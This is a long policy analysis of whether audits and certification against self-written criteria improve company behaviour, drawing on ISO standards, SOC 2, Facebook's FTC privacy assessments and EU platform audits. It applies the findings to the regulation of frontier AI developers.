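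The scope can be hard to find. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard's name and a date in October 2025 but no scope, so a reader can't tell whether the certificate covers model training, the products Anthropic sells, or both. Anyone can ask the certification body, which must normally disclose the scope. But it must keep the statement of applicability confidential unless the company publishes it or agrees to its release, so the public may know that document's version number without being able to read it. Customers who receive a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes a service company's controls and the tests of them, usually learn much more.

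The software company Salesforce is clearer about coverage, naming three products: Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. It says it has achieved "accreditation" for them, although that term refers to the approval of certification bodies, and that this demonstrates that its AI practices meet "rigorous global benchmarks". The auditors would have examined how Salesforce manages the products, but a customer could easily conclude that somebody had tested them against a common safety benchmark. Certification bodies have to stop clients from implying that a certificate covers a product, but a list of product names can give that impression even when the company only means to describe the scope.

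### Why the European Union wanted a different standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. When ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, some lawyers thought it would meet this requirement. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), DLA Piper expected European standards bodies to adopt it as a harmonised standard, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law.

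The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) disagreed. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published after the Act entered into force in August 2024, called ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the law. The main objection was that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

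A company's hiring software might wrongly reject one qualified applicant in fifty. If the company still fills every post with good people and nobody complains, the risk to its objectives is small. But the rejected applicants have lost the chance of a job, and the Act requires the provider to manage that harm.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals and society, so the company would at least have to consider those applicants. This makes the contrast smaller than the JRC suggests. But the standard lets the company decide what level of harm is acceptable, rather than requiring it to reduce the harm to a level that the law would accept.

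The JRC had two further objections. International standards mostly concern organisations, whereas the Act regulates products from design until after sale. The JRC also wanted requirements precise enough to verify, with tests to show that safeguards work. The brief presents its authors' own views, but the European Commission, in its *General FAQ*, cites the mismatch in goals and definitions as its reason for requesting a new standard.

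ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the European committee responsible for AI standards had started writing its own quality-management standard and had declined to develop two others, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. The draft quality-management standard, prEN 18286, included a procedure for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights (ELOT, *prEN 18286*). It also had a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help certified companies reuse some of their work. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in the draft meant compliance with the Act, so the company no longer chooses the management system's basic purpose.

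CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October. Its main legal benefit applies only after the Commission reviews the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, noted in a later update to its guide that the Commission had not yet cited the standard.

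Even the European approach lets companies set many of their own thresholds. The JRC accepted that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, but it wanted standards to require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective for the Act's purposes. Under a similar rule, our developer could still propose 50%, but it would have to justify that number by reference to the people at risk, and an assessor could reject the justification.

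Frontier developers don't yet face such a rule through these standards, because the European Commission's request covered high-risk systems and excluded the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties fall under the Code of Practice. The Commission explains that the code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can.

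## Does certifying a firm's own system improve what the firm does?

A certificate shows that a company runs the management system it designed, but the public cares more about whether the company then pollutes less, injures fewer workers or breaks fewer laws. Researchers have compared certified and uncertified firms on all three, and most of the larger studies found some improvement, usually modest. Nearly all of them studied factories and other ordinary workplaces, where injuries and emissions are counted.

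### Do better firms choose to be certified?

Suppose an industry's careful factories have four injuries a year per 100 workers and its careless ones have eight. If only the careful ones apply for a safety certificate, this selection effect will give certified factories half the injury rate of the rest, even if certification changes nothing.

A certificate can help a buyer find a safe supplier even if certification doesn't change firms and better firms are just more likely to seek it. A legislator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether it makes firms safer, because careless firms would have to take part too. Illinois will require audits of every large AI developer, so evidence that audits improve firms would support its law, but evidence that better firms volunteer for audits does not.

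In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether safer workplaces seek certification and whether certification makes workplaces safer. They studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that later became the basis for ISO 45001, by combining certification bodies' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces.

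To separate that from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how the two groups changed. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7.5 at the uncertified workplaces and from 10 to 6 at the certified ones, the researchers would attribute only the difference between 7.5 and 6, a 20% reduction, to certification. They estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

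Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A factory might hire a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines. The factory would have become safer without the certificate, but a researcher using matching would credit the certificate. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly assigned ways of hiring and paying auditors, but none of the studies in this section randomly assigned certificates.

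*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification, in a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose work has both features. But a comparison of six Iranian companies, three of them certified, found no overall effect on injuries, and safety improved after certification at only one of the three. A sample that small could easily miss a 20% reduction in injuries, but it does show that certification doesn't always improve safety.

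### Certified factories and pollution

ISO 14001 lets a factory choose its own environmental objectives. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified factories also did better against rules they did not choose, in this case US air-pollution law. Of the 3,709 facilities in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed it as out of compliance.

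Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek a certificate. In Potoski and Prakash's model, the chance was about 1.8% for a facility that had been out of compliance half the time, and about 1% for one that had always or never complied. They therefore adjusted the comparison for each facility's chance of joining, which they estimated from its past compliance, inspections, emissions, size and surroundings.

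Certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or about 28 days a year (the paper's conclusion gives the more cautious figure of 25). The standard error implies a range from about 4 days to about 52. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for why facilities joined. Before that adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the model of why facilities joined, although several other models gave similar results.

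Certification seems to have helped most at facilities with more to fix. When Potoski and Prakash looked only at facilities with perfect past records, the estimated benefit fell to 6.5 points. They suggest that the management system helps firms that break the law out of ignorance, while the outside audit deters those that would break it deliberately. The managers and regulators they interviewed often mentioned this deterrent effect. But Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of how certification worked, and they could not rule out that other voluntary programmes explained part of the benefit. They also did not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law behind it were weaker.

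That last caution matters for frontier AI. Inspectors enforced detailed rules on pollution controls at certified factories, and a good management system helped the factories comply. An audit could make our invented developer more careful about its own 50% limit, but the government sets no limit that the audit could also help it meet.

A facility can comply better with American air rules without polluting less, because the rules mostly govern equipment and record-keeping. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) compared emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced theirs by more, after controlling for past emissions and compliance and for the decision to join. The "weak sword" is ISO 14001's limited monitoring and punishment of its members, so the result is some evidence that a programme can work without severe penalties.

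Later studies suggest that the benefit varies. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) found a significant reduction in toxic releases among the top 10% of polluters in American transport equipment manufacturing. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi followed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that adopting ISO 14001 helped lower their carbon intensity, meaning their emissions relative to the size of their business. A growing company can lower its intensity while emitting more in total, and climate change depends on the total. An AI developer could likewise halve the share of conversations in which its model gives dangerous help, yet give more dangerous help overall if the number of conversations tripled.

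Not every study has found an improvement. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements?* cites several with less favorable results. It also notes that most facilities with all or part of an environmental management system never have an outsider certify it. This complicates comparisons between certified and uncertified facilities. If many of the uncertified ones run similar systems, a small difference between the groups may mean that certification adds little to systems that already work well.

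### A certificate without the system

Factories with the same certificate can run very different systems. Research published in 2011 on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified factories as a whole did not perform significantly better on the environment than uncertified ones. Certified factories that had implemented the standard well did perform better, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. A survey of American certificate holders also found that they varied greatly in what they had done to earn the certificate.

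The 2011 result has its own selection problem, because a well-run factory may both follow the standard closely and pollute less for other reasons. Still, some factories passed with a version of the system that did little for the environment, even though certification auditors are supposed to check that staff follow it, and the certificate did not distinguish these factories from the others. Illinois audit reports should be more useful, because their assessment of internal controls could show whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.

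Management systems can also help a company without helping anyone else. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, were afterwards far less likely to go out of business. Survival is good for owners and staff, but a company can survive for decades while selling a harmful product. Selection may also explain part of the result, since managers who expect to close next year have little reason to pay for a certificate, and matching companies on their past records would not reveal those expectations.

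### An industry code without outside audits

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also used management systems but did not originally rely on outside auditors. The industry's trade association made its members join and threatened to expel those that consistently fell short. Potoski and Prakash report that King and Lenox (2000), who called the programme self-regulation "without sanctions", found no sign that it reduced members' pollution.

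The outside audit may explain the difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001, which would fit what managers told Potoski and Prakash about audits discouraging cheats. But Responsible Care included every member of the association, willing or not, whereas factories chose to seek ISO 14001 certificates. Some of ISO 14001's apparent advantage could therefore come from the factories' eagerness, which the statistical models failed to capture.

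Two voluntary government programmes that Potoski and Prakash discuss suggest another explanation. In one, electric utilities promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would cut their emissions, but they reduced carbon dioxide by no more than other utilities did. In the other, the agency picked particular toxic chemicals and asked firms to release less of them, and releases of those chemicals fell significantly among the firms that joined. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that having an outsider choose the target can matter as much as having an outsider do the audit.

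### When the law requires a plan

Some American states have required factories to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, without telling them how much to cut or how. These laws are the closest precedent for the state AI laws. They also largely avoid the problem of volunteers, because a factory cannot choose whether the law applies to it.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws of this kind in 14 states, using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps to prevent toxic waste, such as changing a production process.

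However, the states chose to pass these laws, so a weaker form of selection remains. A state whose voters care about pollution may pass a planning law and also put pressure on its factories in other ways. A planning law may also have most of its effect early, when staff first look for waste and find the cheap improvements. Auditors could similarly find more in a developer's first audit than in its fifth.

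Plants also report their own toxic releases, so a law can change the figures without changing the pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that had been understating its releases might start reporting them honestly and so appear to pollute more.

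*The impact of pollution prevention* gives some evidence that the work itself was real. It studied 370,000 projects that American facilities had reported to the federal government, each meant to reduce a toxic chemical at its source. The average project cut releases of its target chemical by 9% to 16% in the first year. It compared that chemical with others from the same facility, which had the same managers and inspectors, or with the same chemical at other facilities in the industry. A general improvement in how a facility was run would have affected its other chemicals too, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

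Together with Bennear's findings, this makes it plausible that a legal duty to plan reduces pollution by leading firms to carry out more projects. The effect depends on the planning producing a project, and an AI developer that writes a thorough framework without changing how it trains, tests or releases models has only done the planning.

### The PIP breast implants

Averages across thousands of factories can hide a disastrous failure at one of them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material, and many thousands of women received them. EU law required an outside body to assess the company's quality system. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which inspected the factory but did not stop the fraud.

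PIP's written rules called for an approved silicone that was acceptable, but the company secretly used another material. Compliance audits are meant to find this kind of breach. But a quality-system audit mostly examines procedures and records, on the assumption that a factory that follows good procedures will make good products. A manufacturer that keeps convincing records about the approved silicone and knows when the inspectors are coming can pass without anyone testing an implant.

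One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of the certifier. In 2017 the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The court said that national law governs when a patient can claim compensation from a certifier that has failed in its duties.

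Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017), an analysis by a group of English barristers, says certifiers have a duty to be alert. They have some discretion over how they work, but they must use it with due diligence. Once they have evidence of a problem, they may have to restrict or withdraw the certificate.

The duty is sensible for honest manufacturers that make mistakes, since their records will usually contain signs of trouble. It is much less useful against a company that hides those signs, because the certifier has to look harder only after it finds something. Business records might have helped in this case, since a factory that buys too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sells must be filling them with something else.

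European officials had already tried to close this gap. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and another certification company, DQS, told its clients in *Important information about your admission procedure* that all certifiers of medical devices in Europe now had to carry them out. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the 2017 judgment left the industry unsure whether they were still necessary. A new EU regulation on medical devices, adopted later that year, made unannounced audits a legal requirement.

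An auditor of our invented developer could make the same mistake as PIP's certifier by relying on the write-up of the danger test and never checking that the released model was the one tested. But PIP could prepare for its inspectors' visits, whereas an AI auditor can test a model on the market without telling the developer. Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to test this way, because the auditor needs the developer's permission to access them.

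The Illinois law doesn't require auditors to make unannounced visits. The European ruling doesn't bind them, and an American court might rule differently. An auditor who wanted to avoid a lawsuit would still be wise to follow up anything suspicious, such as a test log that ends before the 200th question, and to keep a record of the follow-up.

### Would the results carry over to frontier AI?

The studies with encouraging results all measured countable outcomes, usually across hundreds or thousands of firms. The table compares their measures with the closest equivalents for frontier AI.

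| What researchers counted | Who supplied the figures | Nearest measure for frontier AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months out of compliance with air-pollution law | Regulators | Breaches of the AI laws | Many breaches would be of rules the developer wrote, so a lax framework produces fewer |
| Injuries and illnesses at work | Employers | Safety incidents that developers report | The worst are very rare, and a better audit may uncover more of the others |
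| Pounds of toxic chemicals released | The plants | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | The developer chooses the test, and nobody knows how closely the score tracks real harm |

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether audits work. As an invented example, suppose that each of twelve large developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that audits would halve this to 0.5%. That would be a much larger effect than the 20% reduction in workplace injuries. Yet the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 55% with the audits and about 30% without them. After ten such years, somebody who began by thinking it equally likely that the audits worked or did nothing would be only about 65% sure that they worked.

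Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group. Viswanathan and colleagues could compare certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and Bennear could compare plants under different state laws. But the Illinois requirement will start applying to all the large developers it covers in the same year, and there may be only a dozen of them. Comparing each developer with its own past won't work well either, because its models will change far more between audits than a chemical plant does.

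Researchers could still measure things that happen more often than catastrophes. When an auditor reruns a danger test, the gap between the new score and the company's reported score shows how far to trust the company's figures, and the public could see whether these gaps shrink from year to year. Researchers could also count how many of the problems auditors found remain a year later. These measures would show whether audits make developers more accurate and diligent, but there would be no direct evidence of whether diligence prevents disasters.

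Coglianese and Lazer's case for letting firms write their own plans is strongest where results are hard to measure, but that also makes it hard to find out whether the plans work. The best evidence comes from industries where regulators needed such plans least, because they could have counted injuries or chemicals and set limits directly. Results are harder to measure in frontier AI, so there is more reason to use plans there but less chance of learning whether they succeed.

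The factory studies make it reasonable to expect that regular outside audits will lead AI developers to follow their procedures more closely, especially when developers have been careless and when auditors check the work as well as the records. They give much less reason to expect stricter limits on risk. Researchers measured pollution, injuries and breaches of the law, which matter whatever the company promised. They did not measure whether certified firms later set themselves harder targets, as our developer would have to do for an audit to lower its limit from 50% to 20%.

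## What happened when companies were audited on controls they had written?

Data centres, Facebook and Europe's largest online platforms have all hired auditors to check them against criteria they wrote at least in part. Outsiders later rewrote the rules for the data centres and Facebook, so we can compare the audits before and after. The basic duties in the European law governing the platforms have not changed, but its audits show what happens when a legislature writes the duties and leaves some of the words undefined.

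### Data centres and SAS 70

When a firm outsources its payroll, a mistake at the payroll company can end up in the firm's accounts. The firm's auditor can't easily inspect the payroll company, and neither can the auditors of its other clients. In the early 1990s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced a standard, SAS 70, under which one auditor examined the payroll company's controls and wrote a report that all the clients' auditors could use.

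The payroll company's managers decided which controls the auditor would examine. The auditor was not allowed to choose them, so managers who overlooked an important control might never find out, according to *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) by ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors. This was tolerable while the readers were other accountants, who could do extra checks if a report left something out.

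SAS 70 covered only controls that affected financial reporting, but data centres and cloud companies found that a SAS 70 report reassured customers worried about security. A hospital might ask for one to confirm that its outsourced pharmacy protected patients' privacy. Many large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval".

Mike Klein, who ran the data-centre company Online Tech, had seen SAS 70 reports with as few as 11 control objectives and as many as 49. A control objective is a result that controls should achieve, such as keeping strangers out of the server room. Some operators advertised their audits even though they had failed several of their own objectives. Klein had a commercial reason to criticise competitors' reports, but such a wide range is unsurprising when the standard has no fixed list of objectives.

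A list of 11 demanding objectives could protect customers better than a list of 49 trivial ones. Customers could judge how demanding a company's objectives were by reading the whole report, but not from an advertisement that mentioned only "SAS 70".

### What SOC 2 changed

In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report. SOC 1 covers controls that affect clients' accounts. Managers still choose those controls, but they must choose ones that address risks they have identified, and sign a statement about whether the controls are suitable. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 is a shorter public report on the same subjects.

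The largest change was in SOC 2. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) explains that the auditor judges a firm's controls against criteria that the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart publish, instead of the firm's own objectives.

Under SAS 70, a data centre with no procedure for cancelling the passwords of staff who leave could write 11 objectives that didn't mention passwords, and the auditor could truthfully report that it had met them all. An auditor preparing a SOC 2 report on security has to assess whether the firm's controls prevent unauthorised access, and would find that they don't.

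| | SAS 70 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives for the controls | The firm wrote them | The accounting bodies publish criteria |
| The controls themselves | The firm designed them | The firm designs them |
| Subjects | The firm chose, and often went beyond financial reporting | The firm chooses one or more of the five |
| Services covered | The firm chose | The firm chooses |
| Readers | In practice, anybody | Customers, regulators and others who understand the subject |

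A firm can still get a favourable SOC 2 report by limiting what the auditor examines. The audit could cover security but not privacy, or the firm's oldest product but not the one most customers use. The firm can also choose a report that covers only the design of its controls, without testing whether they work. If it has them tested, it chooses the period the tests cover, and in 2011 there was no generally accepted minimum. Auditors are supposed to consider whether the period and subjects covered will meet readers' needs, but they have to raise any objection with the client paying them.

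Klein complained that this freedom kept customers from comparing firms against a single standard. He also noticed companies announcing "SSAE 16 SOC 2 Certification", which doesn't exist, and predicted that firms would abuse the new labels as they had the old one. He wrote soon after the change, so his article is better evidence about the rules than about how the market later behaved.

The new criteria stopped firms from passing by writing easy objectives. A customer who reads the full SOC 2 report is much better off than before, because the security criteria are the same for every firm. Some customers still look only for the label, however, and SOC 3, the report that a firm may publish freely, omits the description of the auditor's tests.

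SOC 2 also shows that an audit can combine a firm's own promises with outside rules. When a report covers privacy, the firm has to follow both its own privacy notice and the AICPA's Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, so it could keep every promise in an undemanding notice and still fail to meet the principles.

### Facebook's nine assertions

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American regulator of consumer privacy, accused Facebook of deceiving users about how much of their information it kept private. Facebook settled, and the FTC's 2012 order required it to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was reasonably designed to address privacy risks, and to have an outsider assess the program every two years for 20 years.

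The order let Facebook decide most of what the programme contained. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said it had defined the programme by nine assertions, supported by 61 controls. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, tested those controls and gave an opinion on whether they were effective.

Gray (2018) studied the redacted public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. She quotes PwC's explanation that Facebook's management "developed the company-specific criteria (assertions)". She argues that such assessments can be circular, because a company asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable and the auditor certifies the programme based on that assertion.

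Calling the assessment circular is slightly unfair, since PwC did test whether the controls existed and worked. But an auditor's test can be as simple as asking an employee a question or confirming that a policy is on the website. Google's assessment covered seven points, one of which was that Google had employees working on privacy. All seven could be true of a company that used people's data in ways they would hate.

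Facebook wrote its own privacy criteria in 2012, although it could have used established ones. It told the FTC that it had adopted the AICPA's privacy principles as a benchmark, but Gray found that its assertions did not follow them. The AICPA recommended these principles but did not require them. Ireland's data protection regulator had also asked Facebook for 45 specific privacy changes. Facebook therefore lacked a justification available to defenders of self-written criteria for AI, who can say that nobody else has yet written good ones.

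Gray also quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to "a high-jump over a bar of their own design". The expert wanted companies to publish their standards so that customers could see how demanding they were. Facebook's public reports were too heavily redacted for customers to judge this.

### A control that Facebook replaced

PwC found a problem in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook let phone makers and other device manufacturers retrieve users' data after they went through a certification process. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* reports that there was only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked what these partners did. PwC warned that this made it harder to detect devices that handled privacy settings wrongly.

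Facebook then replaced the control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data-use policy, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and found no exceptions.

The new control was much easier to pass, because a signed agreement satisfied it whether or not the manufacturer kept to the agreement. Our AI developer would be doing the same thing if its model scored 52% and it then replaced its 50% limit with a promise that staff would read the test results. Auditing standards treat criteria as biased if a company arbitrarily changes them to remove a bad result, so PwC had grounds to object to the replacement.

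In emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018), FTC officials complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme. PwC replied that its assessment did not cover companies Facebook had bought but still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It addressed this reply to Facebook, its client, and expected Facebook to pass it on to the FTC.

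Facebook added a control on acquisitions in 2015, and PwC tested it for the next report. The timing suggests the FTC's questions may have helped. But FTC officials had to write again in 2017, after they had received the result of the assessment, to confirm what PwC had covered.

### Cambridge Analytica

PwC's next report covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 and found Facebook's privacy controls effective. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) points out that Facebook knew during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining company, had wrongly acquired millions of people's private data.

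The clean report doesn't prove that PwC tested carelessly. If the controls did not require Facebook to deal properly with developers who passed data on, PwC could have tested every control accurately and still missed the affair. Wider criteria would have helped only if PwC had also looked for incidents, since Facebook had no reason to draw attention to this one.

Similarly, PwC gave Google's privacy programme a clean report in 2012, and the FTC sued Google that year after the Wall Street Journal reported that it had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. In both cases journalists, not auditors, prompted the regulator to act. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau who had praised the assessments in 2012, later told MLex that "we probably would write them differently".

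A clean report can also protect a company from its regulator. In a dissent that Gray cites from a different case, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it. Lauren Edelman had described judges giving similar weight to employers' procedures. If Ohlhausen's view had prevailed, a company with easy criteria could have used its good report as a defence.

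### The 2020 order

PwC changed its conclusion about Facebook's privacy controls before the FTC revised the rules. In its report on the two years to February 2019, PwC found that Facebook had no properly designed control for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC also criticised how Facebook authorised developers, trained staff and vetted new products. PwC could not complete the assessment, but said that if it had, it would have found the privacy controls not effective enough.

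In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then set out in ten parts what the new privacy programme must contain. Facebook has to assess its privacy risks every year. Before it launches or changes a product, it must review the risks and, if they are material, record any other safeguards it knew of but decided not to use, and why. It must monitor app developers with manual reviews, automated scans and yearly tests, and can no longer rely on their signatures alone.

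The order is just as specific about the assessor's work:

- As before, the FTC must approve the assessor, and Facebook can now remove the assessor only if a majority of an independent committee of its board agrees.
- The assessor must judge each of the ten parts, name any gaps or weaknesses, and explain why the evidence is sufficient.
- No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management.
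- If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through the period, the assessor must judge the new version for the time it was in effect and explain the basis for it separately.
- Within 30 days of confirming that outsiders have probably misused the data of 500 or more users, in breach of its terms, Facebook must report this to both the assessor and the FTC.

The rule on changed safeguards would have made it harder to replace the device-maker control unnoticed, and the rule on incidents would have brought Cambridge Analytica to the assessor's attention.

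Facebook still identifies its own risks and designs most of the safeguards, so it has much of the say over how much risk to accept. The order's firmest limits are also outside the assessor's main task, which is to examine the privacy programme. For example, a separate part of the order requires Facebook to stop outside companies from retrieving deleted information from its servers within 30 days of its deletion. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and privacy groups said the settlement created a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business.

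### What Protiviti found

Facebook hired Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its new assessor. Protiviti's first report ran to more than 230 pages and covered the six months from late October 2020. Swift (2021) obtained the executive summary and reported on it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It found the privacy programme's structure "appropriately comprehensive" and its main foundations in place, but said that the programme's gaps and weaknesses showed that "substantial additional work is required".

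In its letter delivering the report, Facebook (2021) called the order a "watershed moment". It cited a new privacy department, a large increase in the number of safeguards the assessor had examined, and nine meetings of its board's privacy committee. A company can do all of this without protecting anybody's data better, although a company that had done none of it would be less able to improve its protection.

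| Period | Who decided what the programme had to contain | Evidence rule | Public pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 (PwC) | Mostly Facebook | PwC could give an opinion on management's assertions | Low | Effective |
| 2017–19 (PwC) | Mostly Facebook | Same order as before | Very high | PwC would have found it not effective |
| 2020–21 (Protiviti) | The FTC set ten parts, and Facebook designed most safeguards | No primary reliance on management's assertions | High | Foundations in place, with gaps and weaknesses |

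The new order does not fully explain the more critical report, because PwC had already become critical under the old one. By the time it did, the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Public pressure may have made PwC more careful about its own reputation. PwC also knew about Cambridge Analytica by then, so it knew where to look for problems.

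The device-maker case is better evidence of how criteria affect an audit's findings. PwC worked under the same order in 2013 and 2015, with no comparable scandal in between. The exception disappeared after Facebook changed the control. As long as PwC accepted the new control, more diligent work would not have restored the exception, because the manufacturers had signed the agreement.

The effect of the evidence rules is the hardest to isolate, because the FTC introduced them together with new criteria and Facebook also had a new assessor. Under the guidelines PwC had followed, an assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and MLex reports that written policies were often enough. Requiring better evidence should help an auditor notice when staff ignore a policy, but it would not have shown that the policy itself was too weak. The 2020 order also requires assessors to name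 any gaps they find, so they list gaps partly because they were told to.

The public learned little about the gaps themselves. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the released version left out the detailed account of the weaknesses, among other information. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision made the FTC accept Facebook's confidentiality claims unless the agency could show that Facebook did not treat the information as confidential.

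In 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order that would stop the company, by then called Meta, from making money from children's data. Insurance Journal (2023) mentioned the "gaps and weaknesses" that Protiviti had found. Meta's response to the proposal, *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), quoted Protiviti's phrase "appropriately comprehensive" and said the company had complied with every requirement after the first assessment. Both quotations were accurate. Meta also challenged the FTC's power to change the order, which the agency addressed in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*.

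### Europe's online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The legislature wrote the duties, so the platforms have much less freedom to set the standards they are audited against than Facebook had in 2012.

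But some of the duties use words that the law doesn't define. For instance, platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way, but the law doesn't set a number of hours. An auditor could use the platform's own definition, develop a different one, or decline to reach a conclusion. If a platform aims to answer within 24 hours, the auditor can count how often it does, but a platform that allows itself a week could pass more easily.

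In the first round of audits, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024, the platforms supplied some of the benchmarks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, criticises the reports but lists the disclosure of these benchmarks as one of their useful features. Once a benchmark is public, outsiders can compare it with other platforms' benchmarks and with the law.

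The legal duty applies even if an auditor accepts a weak definition. The European Commission could decide that a week isn't timely and penalise a platform that had always met its own target. An American official would find it harder to overrule the AI developer's limit of 50%, because the state AI laws contain no general duty to keep risk low.

Other duties leave less to interpret. Platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising and must show that declaration to other users. An auditor can try the feature and look for the label, though someone still has to decide how prominent the label should be. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used the audit reports to compare how platforms implement this duty.

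Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that nearly all of the first 19 audits contained negative conclusions. Each audit report covers many duties, so most of the results could still be positive. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% of the total in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

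Platforms may have fixed problems that the first auditors found, which is what the law intends. But Facebook's device-maker control also produced better results in its second assessment. To tell real improvement from easier benchmarks, a reader would need to check whether each platform had kept the same definitions and the same auditor.

X, formerly Twitter, did not. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other firms and made unfavourable findings about duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the switch as a way to avoid FTI's recommendations. A company may have ordinary reasons to change auditors, but the change would discourage criticism from any firm that wanted to keep a platform as a client.

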